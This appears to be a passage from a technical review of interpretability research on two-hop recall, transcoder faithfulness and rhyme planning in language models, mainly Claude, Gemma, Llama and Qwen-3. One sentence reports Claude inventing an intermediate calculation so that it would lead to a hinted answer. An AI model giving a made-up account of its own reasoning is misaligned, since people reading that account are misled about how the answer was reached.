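That is a very specific effect for two neurons, and it was found without a transcoder. It is the best evidence so far that the Texas step is not just an artifact of transcoders. However, it comes from Llama, so it is of little use in judging how accurate Claude's graphs are.

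The way the groups were formed is also a reason for some caution. Arora and colleagues find it striking that their neurons fall into the same six groups, but they knew the groups in advance and left out more than 90% of the neurons they had traced. Some labels also fit loosely. Of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. The group could almost as well be called "Texas", so the circuit separates city from state less clearly than the diagram suggests. One of the three "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un".

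A second experiment used much gentler changes and all 50 questions. Arora and colleagues took one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", and scaled its activity to between 0 and 2 times normal. For most questions, some setting in this range changed Llama's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

A modest change to one neuron makes Llama answer with the state, the unstated middle entity. Llama must therefore have had the state available at that point, strongly enough to beat every other word. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the step from state to capital happens inside the network. That may well be right, but the same thing would happen if Llama had derived "Texas" and "Austin" separately from "Dallas" and this neuron made it favour capitals. Suppressing the Texas neurons tests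 the second hop more directly, since it changed *which* capital Llama named.

### Reading and moving internal states

Before attribution graphs, researchers studied two-hop recall by reading or changing the network's internal states directly. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the two hops separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate entity is Stevie Wonder. The first test checked whether mentioning "Superstition", instead of a song by someone else, made the model's internal state point more strongly to Stevie Wonder. The second strengthened that internal signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. The evidence for the first hop was substantial and grew with model size, while the evidence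 for the second was moderate on average and did not grow with size.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for this weakness. They found that models work out the intermediate entity in early layers and begin the second hop only afterwards. By then, the model may already have passed the layers that store the second fact. To test this, they copied an internal state from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the model could process it again. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such patch produced the right answer. In these cases, the model had both facts but worked out the first too late to use it for the second. Because the 66% comes from trying many patches, it doesn't measure how well any single patch works.

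Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, report measurements that fit this explanation. They trained small transformers on made-up biographies and measured how much information about a person they could read from each layer. In ordinary transformers that had memorised 20,000 people, the readable information reached half its final level 65% of the way through the layers. With 100,000 people, it reached that point 92% of the way through. A network storing this much may retrieve a fact with almost no layers left for a second hop.

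Massoli and colleagues also ran a clean test of whether intermediate entities contribute to the answer. They used a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times. The model had four layers, applied six times, and a vocabulary of only 217 tokens. Other researchers had trained it to follow chains of made-up facts. Given a starting entity and a list of relations, it had to name the entity at the end of the chain. In training, neither the question nor the answer included the entities in between.

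The test on ten-step chains went like this:

1. Simple linear classifiers, trained on the model's internal states, identify which part of a state represents the current entity.
2. The experimenters take that part from a second chain, which has reached a different entity but has the same relations still to come.
3. They insert it into the first chain at a single token position and let the model continue.

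The later entities and the final answer then followed the second chain. As a control, Massoli and colleagues took the replacement from a chain that had reached the same entity through different relations. The model still gave the original answer in over 99.5% of cases. It apparently represents each entity the same way regardless of which relations led to it, and uses that representation to compute the later steps.

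For Texas, the equivalent finding would be that Dallas, Houston and a description of the Alamo all produce the same internal representation of "Texas", and that the representation produced by any one of them could replace the others in every later question about the state. This is hard to check with a transcoder dictionary because its features are narrow. Swapping hidden states between prompts would avoid this problem.

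But the looped model is weak evidence about whether Gemma or Claude works this way. It was trained only to follow chains, and memorising the endpoint of every chain would hardly help it with new ones. A language model's training data includes many texts that mention Dallas and Austin together, so memorising that link could help it. The looped model shows that transformers can learn true step-by-step recall when their training strongly favours it.

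### Changing the fact in the weights

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited facts into Gemma 2 2B and checked whether the model's attribution graphs showed the change. This is a useful test of the graphs because the experimenter knows what changed in the network. The edits concern single facts, so the test is only indirectly relevant to two-hop recall.

In their main example, they changed the weights so that Gemma placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The editing method, MEMIT, makes small changes to the MLP weights of several layers, here layers 3 to 10. They drew one graph before the edit and one after, using the same CLT for both, and compared the features.

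The edit changed the graphs roughly where one would expect. A feature that responds to phrases like "Grand Palais at Paris" vanished from the end of the prompt, and a feature for phrases like "in Rome, Italy" appeared. New features also appeared in layers 7 to 10 at the last word of the subject, where MEMIT had made the edit. Some of the new features were for Roman mythology and the papacy rather than the word "Rome".

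However, the comparison is very noisy. Over 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the later graph counted as new. That share dropped to 14.0% when Friedman and Song discarded every feature that had moved no more than features do on prompts about unedited facts. Some highly ranked features came up after a dozen unrelated edits and had no interpretable meaning. These probably reflect editing itself rather than any particular fact.

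To check whether the remaining features mattered, Friedman and Song changed them in the unedited model, over 24 edits. Activating the top 5% of the remaining new features raised the new answer's score by 8.16 points, compared with 4.94 for the same number of features chosen by influence alone. Features chosen by influence were better for suppressing the old answer, lowering its score by 35.3 points, compared with 24.8 for the features picked out by comparing graphs.

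The edit also made the graphs worse. On edited facts, the share of prompt-to-answer influence that runs through features rather than error terms fell by about 0.3. Training the CLT further on the edited model didn't restore it. A CLT therefore best describes the network it was originally trained on, and part of a newly written fact ends up in the error terms, which can't be interpreted.

The same kind of edit would make a good test of two-hop recall without a transcoder. The test would change the single fact "Dallas is in Texas" to "Dallas is in California" and then ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model that goes through the state should answer "Sacramento", while one that relies on a direct association between Dallas and Austin should still answer "Austin". But "Austin" could also mean that the edit didn't carry over to the question's wording, since edited models often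 apply a new fact in one phrasing but not in another, as Friedman and Song point out. It would therefore help to confirm first that the model answers "California" when the prompt asks for the state in similar words.

### How often the answer comes through the middle entity

None of the experiments on capitals measures how often Gemma or Llama relies mainly on the state. The 97 out of 100 figure is for how many graphs contain the intermediate entity, and the 72.8% is for the effect of injected features. Either could be high even if the model got most of its answers directly from the city.

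The 2024 work by Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues comes closer to measuring how often models use the two-hop route. They found signs of the full route in more than 80% of prompts for some types of question, but far less evidence on average. Differences between question types might explain why Birardi and Paulo's results range from 77.8% for authors to 18.9% for painters. The spread might also come from their sorting rules, which they had developed on state capitals.

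Direct association is most likely when the starting entity and the answer often occur together in the training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude such cases by keeping only questions whose starting entity and answer were unlikely to have appeared together in training. Of these, they considered only questions where the model knew both facts. Without writing out any steps, the best models combined the two facts correctly about 80% of the time when the intermediate entity was a country, but about 5% of the time when it was a year.

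Models can therefore do two-hop recall when no shortcut is available, at least when the intermediate step is a place. States are presumably much like countries in this respect, so the two-step account is more likely to hold for the Dallas question than for many others. A shortcut very likely exists for this question too, because Dallas and Austin are large cities in the same state and many texts mention both. A model may well use both routes together on this prompt, as Lindsey and colleagues concluded for Claude, and rely much more on Texas when the prompt names a small town that rarely appears in the same text as Austin.

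## Whether cross-layer transcoders hide or invent the middle step

Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for the Dallas prompt contains both a route through Texas and a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin". Either could be an artifact of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) used to build the graph. The CLT might leave out a step that the network performs, which would make part of the Texas route look direct, or it might show a Texas step that the network doesn't rely on. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that CLT training favours leaving steps out.

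### A two-step computation rewritten as one step

Lange and colleagues built a tiny network by hand so that they would know its true mechanism. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true only when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the numbers within each pair, and the second layer's single neuron combines the results.

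They then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them matched the four inputs for which the answer is "true", and each of these features wrote the results of the comparisons and the final answer at once. A graph based on this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept both steps.

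The sparsity penalty rewards this kind of rewriting. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, the cost of an active feature is proportional to

tanh(c · ‖W‖ · a)

where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant and ‖W‖ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one long vector. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a feature writes to one layer and that c‖W‖a equals 2. It then costs tanh 2, or about 0.964. Three more decoder vectors of the same length, for three later layers, only double the joined length, because the length of a joined vector is the square root of the sum of squares. The cost rises to tanh 4, or about 0.999. A second feature at a later layer would have cost another 0.964. It is therefore much cheaper for an early feature to write a later result than for a later feature to compute it.

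Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the decoder lengths separately, so that the penalty for four vectors is four times the penalty for one. They had not tried this, but a reader who had, while training CLTs for Qwen-3, reported little change in how active features were spread over the layers. This is only one informal report, but the formula may explain it. If the sum still goes inside the tanh, the penalty in the example rises to tanh 8, which is still less than 1, so the extra vectors add almost nothing to it.

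### Per-layer and cross-layer graphs of real models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a full-sized language model, so Lange and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcoder. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in closely matched ways. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer.

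They also drew graphs of Gemma 2 2B for memorised texts, sentences written for the purpose and ordinary internet text, and measured how much of the positive influence in each graph came from each layer's features. All layers contributed comparable amounts in the per-layer graphs, but nearly all the positive influence in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers.

Neither result shows that a step is missing, because CLTs are partly designed to merge repeated work. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the network has to keep strengthening a piece of information to keep it readable. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for this at each layer, while a CLT can use one early feature that writes to all of them. That early feature then gets credit for what all those layers add. This could produce both patterns even if the CLT left out nothing of interest. The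 Gemma comparison also used transcoders from two different groups, and differences in training may explain some of the gap.

Lange and colleagues suggest telling merging from skipping by comparing the directions in which an earlier and a later layer write. If the directions are largely unrelated, the earlier layer has computed something separate that the later layer uses, rather than just strengthening a signal.

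Ameisen and colleagues had already published a case where a CLT may merge too much. They drew a per-layer graph and a CLT graph for their small research model, 18L, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the answer is "Denmark". The average path length from prompt to answer was 3.7 in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the CLT graph. Some of this shortening looks harmless, because the per-layer graph had a path of length 7 made up only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1.

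However, the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that 18L really works this way. That condition matters because the per-layer graph also describes a stand-in for 18L, not 18L itself. But the link from Copenhagen to Denmark is very similar to the link from Dallas to Texas, so this case is closer to the Dallas claim than any toy Boolean example is.

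Lange and colleagues' most detailed comparison concerns the MIT License, a standard text that developers attach to their software. Gemma has memorised it and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or".

In the per-layer graph, two groups of features combine to produce this word. One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Words of the licence also connect directly to the "sell" group. On this account, Gemma relies heavily on its general knowledge of grammar, and memory adds a correction.

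The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell" and another active at every comma in this particular list. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either respond to single tokens or are active on almost any text. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb-list features. Someone with only this graph would conclude that Gemma recites the licence from memory.

The researchers tested the verb-list features on 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected places in 11 of the new prompts and in none of the controls. When the researchers steered the features in Gemma itself with a multiplier of −0.7, it predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same features were active on an invented licence, and steering them there moved the prediction towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

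The per-layer features therefore have a general effect in Gemma, and the CLT graph lacks them. This is decent evidence that a CLT can miss something real, but weaker evidence that the CLT is wrong about the licence. Reversing a feature that promotes present-tense verbs will favour other verb forms, whether or not Gemma needed that feature to produce "sell". Setting the features to 0 and measuring the probability of "sell" would have been more informative. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma may simply have memorised the passage, in which case the per-layer transcoders would have invented the intermediate structure.

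A CLT also gave an unusual picture of how GPT-2 compares numbers. In a joint review from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues discuss Goodfire's graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible continuation is a number above 11. Some of the CLT's features were active only for years ending close to 11, so they were much narrower than the circuit earlier researchers had described. The review attributes their narrowness to the pressure for sparsity. But one graph covers only one input, so many narrow features might still add up to the general procedure.

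### Whether unfaithfulness matters if the predictions are right

One reader of the paper suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1, where it might give different answers from the network. The reader thought faithfulness was about behaviour on new inputs. Lange agreed that a faithful stand-in should behave like the original on other data, but thought faithfulness requires more. For example, two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same answers on every input even though their circuits differ. The reader was willing to leave the definition open, but cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new inputs.

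That standard is too narrow for testing a claim about mechanism, though it is sensible for someone who wants to know how a model will behave. A graph also implies what interventions will do. The toy CLT agrees with the real network on all 16 inputs, but it implies that blocking everything the first layer passes to the second would leave the answer correct. In the real network, this destroys the answer. Lange's two multiplying models would also produce different outputs if someone altered their intermediate results.

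The Dallas dispute is an example of this. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model that first identifies Texas and one that has memorised the link between Dallas and Austin give the same answer. They should respond differently if someone removes the information that Dallas is in Texas.

### Which part of the Dallas graph is less certain

If CLTs tend to leave steps out, the direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" is the less certain part of Claude's graph. A CLT feature acts only at its own token position, but it can write to all later layers there. Suppose that Claude's early layers recognise the name "Dallas", and that a later MLP layer, at the same token, adds the information that Dallas is in Texas. A Dallas feature could learn to write this information too, with almost no added training penalty. Attention would then carry it to the end of the prompt, where it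 would help activate "say Austin". The graph would show a direct edge even though the model had used Texas as an intermediate step.

The direct edge may still be real. In the August 2025 review, Lindsey and colleagues report that Gemma's graph for "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" also has both a Texas step and direct paths. If that graph came from per-layer transcoders, the only kind the software supported at first, its direct paths would be harder to dismiss, because a per-layer feature can't write the results of later layers. For Claude, the obvious check would be whether the direct edge shrinks in a per-layer graph of the original Dallas prompt. The pairs of graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published are for 18L.

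This bias makes the Texas features somewhat more credible. Every active feature adds to the penalty, and a Dallas feature could have supplied much of the Texas features' output while adding almost nothing to it. The Texas features are active anyway, so they probably help to reconstruct something that Claude's MLP layers really write. Studies of open models have also found Texas features with per-layer transcoders and Texas neurons among the raw neurons, and neither method can skip layers in this way.

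However, a bias towards removing steps doesn't prevent a transcoder from adding some. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a network that computes absolute values, with one input repeated many times in the training data. The transcoder learned a special feature for that input, although the network processes it like any other. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, but one example is enough to show that a transcoder can match a network's outputs by a different mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues also warn in their study of Claude that the indirect, multi-hop effects in their graphs may not exist in the underlying model.

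The transcoder is less likely to invent a Texas feature than to overstate the role of a real one. Claude might represent Texas whenever it reads "Dallas" but get "Austin" from a memorised link between the two cities. The transcoder's "say Austin" features only have to be active at the right times. Since Dallas and Texas are usually represented together on such prompts, these features could detect either one, and training doesn't favour the one that Claude's own neurons use. If Claude relies on the memorised link but the features detect Texas, the graph will contain an edge from Texas to "say Austin" that doesn't match how Claude normally gets the answer.

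Swapping in California features might not expose this error, since the swap could work even if Claude normally produced Austin directly from Dallas. Similarly, the verb-list features in Gemma are active and change the output, but Gemma may be able to recite the licence without them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) partly defends the California swap. The original model produced "Sacramento", and a replacement model that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that the original didn't show. This addresses the worry that the California features correspond to nothing in Claude well, but it doesn't settle which route Claude normally takes to the answer.

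Lange and colleagues recommend a more targeted test that blocks only the information one layer passes to another. On the Dallas prompt, researchers would remove what the MLP layers add about Texas and keep everything else about Dallas. They could estimate the direction to remove without a transcoder, by comparing Claude's internal states on cities in Texas with its states on cities elsewhere. A large fall in the score of "Austin" would mean that Claude normally relies heavily on the Texas step to reach the answer. If the score hardly changed, and a check confirmed that the Texas information was gone, Claude would have to be reaching the answer mostly by the direct route.

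## The rhyme-planning experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the 2025 rhyme-planning experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking its most likely token at every step, the model wrote the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

"Rabbit" has to rhyme with "grab it" and also make sense at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues contrast two ways a model could meet both requirements. It could improvise, writing the line without regard for the rhyme until it reaches the end, then finding a word that both rhymes and fits. Or it could plan, picking a possible last word before it starts the line, then writing the line so that this word fits.

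Anthropic's researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's plain-language account of the work. This counts slightly in favour of the finding that it does plan, because they were less likely to read planning into an ambiguous graph when they didn't expect to find it.

### The graph at the line break

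The team drew the attribution graph backwards from "rabbit". If the model had improvised, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning should have come together on "starving", the last token before the answer. Instead, an important part of the graph was on the newline token, the character that ends the first line:

1. Features on the word "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "it".
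2. The rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline.
3. The "rabbit" and "habit" features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features on "starving", which raise the score of "rabbit".

The full graph also has features for earlier sounds, such as the "ab" in "grab". As far as Lindsey and colleagues could tell, the "rabbit" and "habit" features aren't specific to planning and also respond when those words appear in the model's input.

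CLTs' tendency to skip steps is less of a problem here than in the Dallas graph, because a CLT feature writes only at its own token. Anything the newline features contribute to "rabbit" must therefore pass through Claude's own attention heads to reach the end of the line.

### Decoding a future word and planning it

An active "rabbit" feature on the newline does not by itself show that the model is planning. Earlier researchers often inferred planning when a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal states, could predict a later word. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is not enough. A probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but that task needs no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. For example, in most of the open models covered by *Where’s the Plan?*, a probe can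 read the coming rhyme at the line break, but changing the state there hardly affects the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". Suppose a probe can already decode "Austin" from the model's state at the word "Texas". The model may simply associate the two names and look up the capital separately at "is", in which case removing the early "Austin" representation would not change the later output. If removing it stops the model from outputting "Austin" later, the representation causes the later word, so the model has planned forward.

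Even then, the model hasn't planned backward unless the "Austin" representation also helped produce the word "is". It probably didn't, because a model can easily predict "is" after "The capital of Texas" without representing "Austin".

The rhyme finding therefore contains three claims that need separate tests:

- Forward planning means that an internal representation formed early causes a particular word or rhyme to appear several tokens later. Hanna and Ameisen require the planned token to come at least two tokens after the end of the input, which excludes ordinary prediction of the next token.
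- Backward planning means that the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the planned word.
- The planning site is the token position whose internal state carries the plan and causally drives the later word. In Claude, Lindsey and colleagues place it at the newline.

The criterion for forward planning is fairly easy to meet, because planning a rhyme counts as well as planning a particular word. A model could store "rhymes with *it*" at the line break, write most of the line freely and choose a rhyming word only at the end. This would count as forward planning, although it is close to what Lindsey and colleagues call improvisation. A representation of one particular word, such as "rabbit", is a much clearer sign that the model has chosen its ending in advance.

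### Changing the last word

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues steered the features at the newline in Claude itself. In one set of experiments, they kept the second line through "starving" and measured how the model finished it. In another, they let the model write the whole line again and sampled it 500 times per condition to estimate how often each final word appeared.

| Change at the newline | Completion after "His hunger was like a starving" | Final word when the model rewrites the line |
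|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, gift 1%, bit 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress "rhymes with *it*" | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
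| Suppress "rhymes with *it*", inject "rhymes with *ee*" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The completions in the middle column are the best evidence for forward planning. The words between the newline and the rhyme are the same in every row, so the difference in endings must come from the intervention at the newline, six words earlier.

Suppressing "rabbit" made "habit" almost certain, even though "a starving habit" makes little sense. This fits the claim that the model had two possible endings available at once. Suppressing both left no word clearly more likely than the others.

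The rhyme features can be changed separately from the meaning. When the researchers suppressed "rhymes with *it*", the model preferred "jaguar" and "cobra", which fit the idea of a starving animal but don't rhyme with "grab it". When they also injected "rhymes with *ee*", it chose "chimpanzee", "flea" and "monkey". Like "Sacramento" in the Dallas experiment, these words are too specific to be explained by random damage.

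Suppressing the rhyme features also reduced the "rabbit" and "habit" features to less than 10% of their normal activity. That agrees with the graph, in which the rhyme features activate the word features. But constrained patching may have forced some of this drop, as with the Dallas features.

These interventions were very strong. The diagrams give the suppression strength as −10 times normal in most cases, whereas −2 had been enough to change the answer in the Dallas experiment. To get "green" after "starving", the researchers used −15 for the two original words and "+15× max" for "green", which presumably means 15 times a maximum activation.

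Here too, a negative multiple does more than remove the features' contribution. The fall from 81% to 2% therefore shows that the newline can control the ending, but not how much of the original 81% came from the "rabbit" features there. Some of it could come from the words "starving" and "carrot", which both fit "rabbit", and from a rhyme that the model finds only at the end of the line.

### Changing the words before the rhyme

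Backward planning also requires the plan to affect the words before the rhyme, such as "like". Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph backwards from "like". It contained the same "rabbit" features on the newline, which promoted a group of features for comparisons such as "like a". On this account, the model writes "like" partly because a comparison is a good way to get to "rabbit".

To test for backward planning, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". If the model had chosen its last word without preparing for it, suppressing those features would not be expected to remove the comparison. This is the most direct evidence for backward planning, although it is a single example.

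The rewritten lines give broader evidence. With "green" injected, Lindsey and colleagues got lines such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green", and 73% of the samples ended in "green". When the model had to continue from "a starving", the top three completions ending in "green" totalled only 41%, even though the injection was three times as strong. The model reached the injected word more often when it could choose the preceding words, as backward planning predicts. But "a starving" is an unusually bad way to introduce a colour, and almost any other line might have suited "green" better.

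Even with the line fixed, the model sometimes added a word so that the ending would fit. In "a starving gremlin green", it added "gremlin" as a noun for "starving" to describe, then wrote "green". This may be backward planning over a very short distance.

Suppressing "rabbit" alone had a less clear-cut effect on the rewritten lines. Across all of them, the share ending in "habit" fell from 34% to 26%, while the share ending in "it", such as "So with his beak, he quickly nabbed it", rose from 34% to 44%. The model therefore often finished the rhyme without switching to the second planned word. Anthropic's plain-language account, in which the model switches to a line ending in "habit", is correct for the line that begins "His hunger was" but does not describe the overall change.

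Lines ending in "it" seem to depend little on "rabbit" or "habit", since they still made up 30% when the researchers suppressed both words. Suppressing the rhyme features removed "it" from the most common endings and brought in "blabber", "grabber" and "lab", which keep the "ab" of "grab". Much of what the newline contributes may therefore be information about sounds, and the model may plan a particular word only some of the time.

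There is also reason to doubt that every change in wording serves the new ending. Lindsey and colleagues print six example lines for the condition with both words suppressed, and all six begin with "de": "delighted" twice, and "debating", "delicious", "delightful" and "debated" once each. The lines end in "it", "gift" and "bit", none of which requires an opening word that starts with "de". Three of the six example lines with "green" injected also begin with "de". The most likely explanation is that suppression at this strength has a side effect on the next token. Establishing backward planning therefore requires showing that the new words suit the new ending better than the old words did, not just that the steered line looks very different from the original.

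One could test this by removing the last word of a steered line and checking whether the injected word is easier to reach than it was from the original line. Hanna and Ameisen ran this kind of test on the open Qwen-3 models. For Claude, the evidence is the graph for "like", the change to "a powerful habit" and the rewritten lines.

A "rabbit" feature might also influence the line just by setting its topic, since a line about rabbits will contain different words whether or not it ends in "rabbit". The samples are weak evidence against this. Suppressing the "rabbit" features reduced the share of lines ending in "rabbit" from 22% to 2%, but one of the printed lines, "The rabbit knew he really craved it", is still about a rabbit. The "habit" features are hard to explain by topic, because carrots have little to do with habits. They are probably active because "habit" rhymes with "grab it".

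Lindsey and colleagues saw Claude work backwards in one other case, when they gave it a hard calculation and a hint about the answer. The model made up an intermediate result that would lead to the hinted answer. *What's the plan?* (2026) treats such rationalising as evidence of implicit planning, since the model must have been considering the suggested answer before it wrote the justification. Here the target was in the prompt, whereas Claude had to find "rabbit" itself when writing the couplet.

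### Moving the injection along the poem

The claim about the planning site rests mainly on one experiment with the carrot couplet. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token of the prompt in turn, and measured the probability that the line would end in "green". The intervention worked only at the newline. They also report that the planning features are active only there.

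In Claude, the "green" vector changed the ending from the newline but did nothing at the other tokens. This is surprising if the vector simply pushes the model towards the word "green", because such a push should work best just before the model has to produce the word. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found that pattern in small open models, where the effective position was nearly always the last token of the prompt. The vector may behave differently in Claude because the "green" feature is an ordinary one that responds to the word in text. Having just read "green" is not usually a reason to say it again, but at a line break the model may treat the word as a possible ending.

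The sweep also controls for the strength of the steering. If the intervention changed the ending only by disrupting the network, it should have had some effect at other positions too.

However, the newline may be special for reasons unrelated to poetry. Lindsey and colleagues often found important information on newlines, full stops and other punctuation. In their study of refusals, for instance, "harmful request" features were often active on the newlines after the user's message. Later tokens may therefore read from newlines in many kinds of text, and would have a good chance of picking up a word injected there. The newline could still be the planning site, but it could also be a general store that the model uses for rhymes among other things.

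The frozen attention patterns also limit what the sweep can show. If the heads that supplied the last word attended to the newline in the original run, a vector placed on "hunger" was unlikely to reach the end of the line. The sweep therefore shows which position this particular line's ending came from, but not whether Claude would have used a plan at another position if its attention had been free to change.

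Jacopin writes that the original paper gives no numerical steering strength. This is true of the sweep, although the diagrams for the other carrot experiments do give strengths. Without the sweep's steering strength, one can't tell whether stronger steering would have worked at other positions too.

Jacopin also divides the site claim into parts that can fail separately. The intervention might work at only one position, but that position might not be the newline. And injecting a word at the newline might work even if the model hadn't stored a planned word there. For the carrot couplet, the sweep is evidence that the newline is the only effective position, and the "rabbit" and "habit" features found there are evidence that the model stored a plan.

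### Twenty-five other poems

Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases, or 35 of 50 lines if every poem received both words. Neither word would have been a likely ending without the injection, since the original lines in the published examples end in words such as "night" and "flawed".

Claude put the injected word at the end of the line. A vector that only made the model more likely to say "rabbit" would produce the word as soon as possible, and in Jacopin's small models an injected word usually did come first in the line. For a poem about boxes of books, Claude wrote lines like "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", where "rabbit" is in the rhyming position and "hop and bounce" leads up to it.

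Another published example with "rabbit" injected reads "Soft and slow like a timid hare". The line ends with a similar animal instead of "rabbit", so the injected features seem to carry the meaning of "rabbit" and not just the word. This makes it harder to separate planning from topic in the other "rabbit" lines. "Green" is more convincing on this point, because a line such as "who tried to be helpful and green", written about a bot named Claude, is hardly about the colour.

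The 70% figure measures how often Claude uses a plan that researchers inserted, so it doesn't show how often Claude makes a plan itself. Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the CLT may have no features for the planned words in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan.

If the CLT missed planned words in the other half of the poems, Claude may plan nearly all its rhymes. If those poems involve no planned word, improvisation is about as common as planning, and the carrot couplet shows only one of the model's two methods. The 30% of cases where the injection failed don't help decide between these explanations, because the injection may have been too weak or the word hard to fit into the poem. A better test would take pairs of poems with different rhymes and swap Claude's whole internal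 state at the newline, including in poems where the CLT found no planned word. Nobody is known to have tried this on Claude.

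## Rhyme planning in Qwen-3 models, tested with transcoder features

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models. They drew circuits for five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and tested forward and backward planning separately. This is the closest counterpart in open models to the carrot couplet experiment, but it isn't fully independent of the original work, because Ameisen co-wrote both 2025 papers and Hanna did the research as part of Anthropic's fellows programme.

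The transcoders were per-layer, with 163,840 features per layer, although Jacopin describes them as cross-layer. Per-layer graphs should be less likely to skip steps than the graphs for Claude.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The simplest task requires looking one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an accountant", and it can choose "an" reliably only if it already represents something about the noun. The noun is the second token after the prompt, just far enough ahead to count as forward planning. Choosing the article to fit that noun is a very small case of backward planning.

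The test set has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 require "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately. Every model got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but the two smallest did so by writing "a" every time. Performance on "an" rose steadily through the 4B and 8B models and passed 80% only at 14B.

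In a parallel task, the prompt described five dogs, four of which left, and the model had to continue from "Now there" with "is" or "are". Small models wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but they didn't use the result to choose the verb, which comes one word before the number.

In the 14B model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for accounting are active on "is", the last word of the prompt. They activate features that promote "accountant" or its opening letters, and these in turn activate features that promote "an". Like Claude's "rabbit" features, the accounting features also respond to ordinary text.

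To test this circuit, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun (or the start of it) or had the noun in at least five of its ten top-activating texts. They set these features to 0 where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by 5 where it had chosen the wrong one.

Setting the features to 0 made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Both effects occurred almost entirely in cases that called for "an". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs to plan only when the article should be "an". In that case, a correct "a banana" is not evidence of planning.

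Setting the features to 0 shows what they normally contribute, as with the state features in Gemma. Amplifying them helped the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that these models have the later part of the circuit but don't activate the earlier part strongly enough. Consistent with this, the 4B and 8B models had far fewer active planning features on the "an" cases they got wrong than on the ones they got right, while the 14B model had many in both.

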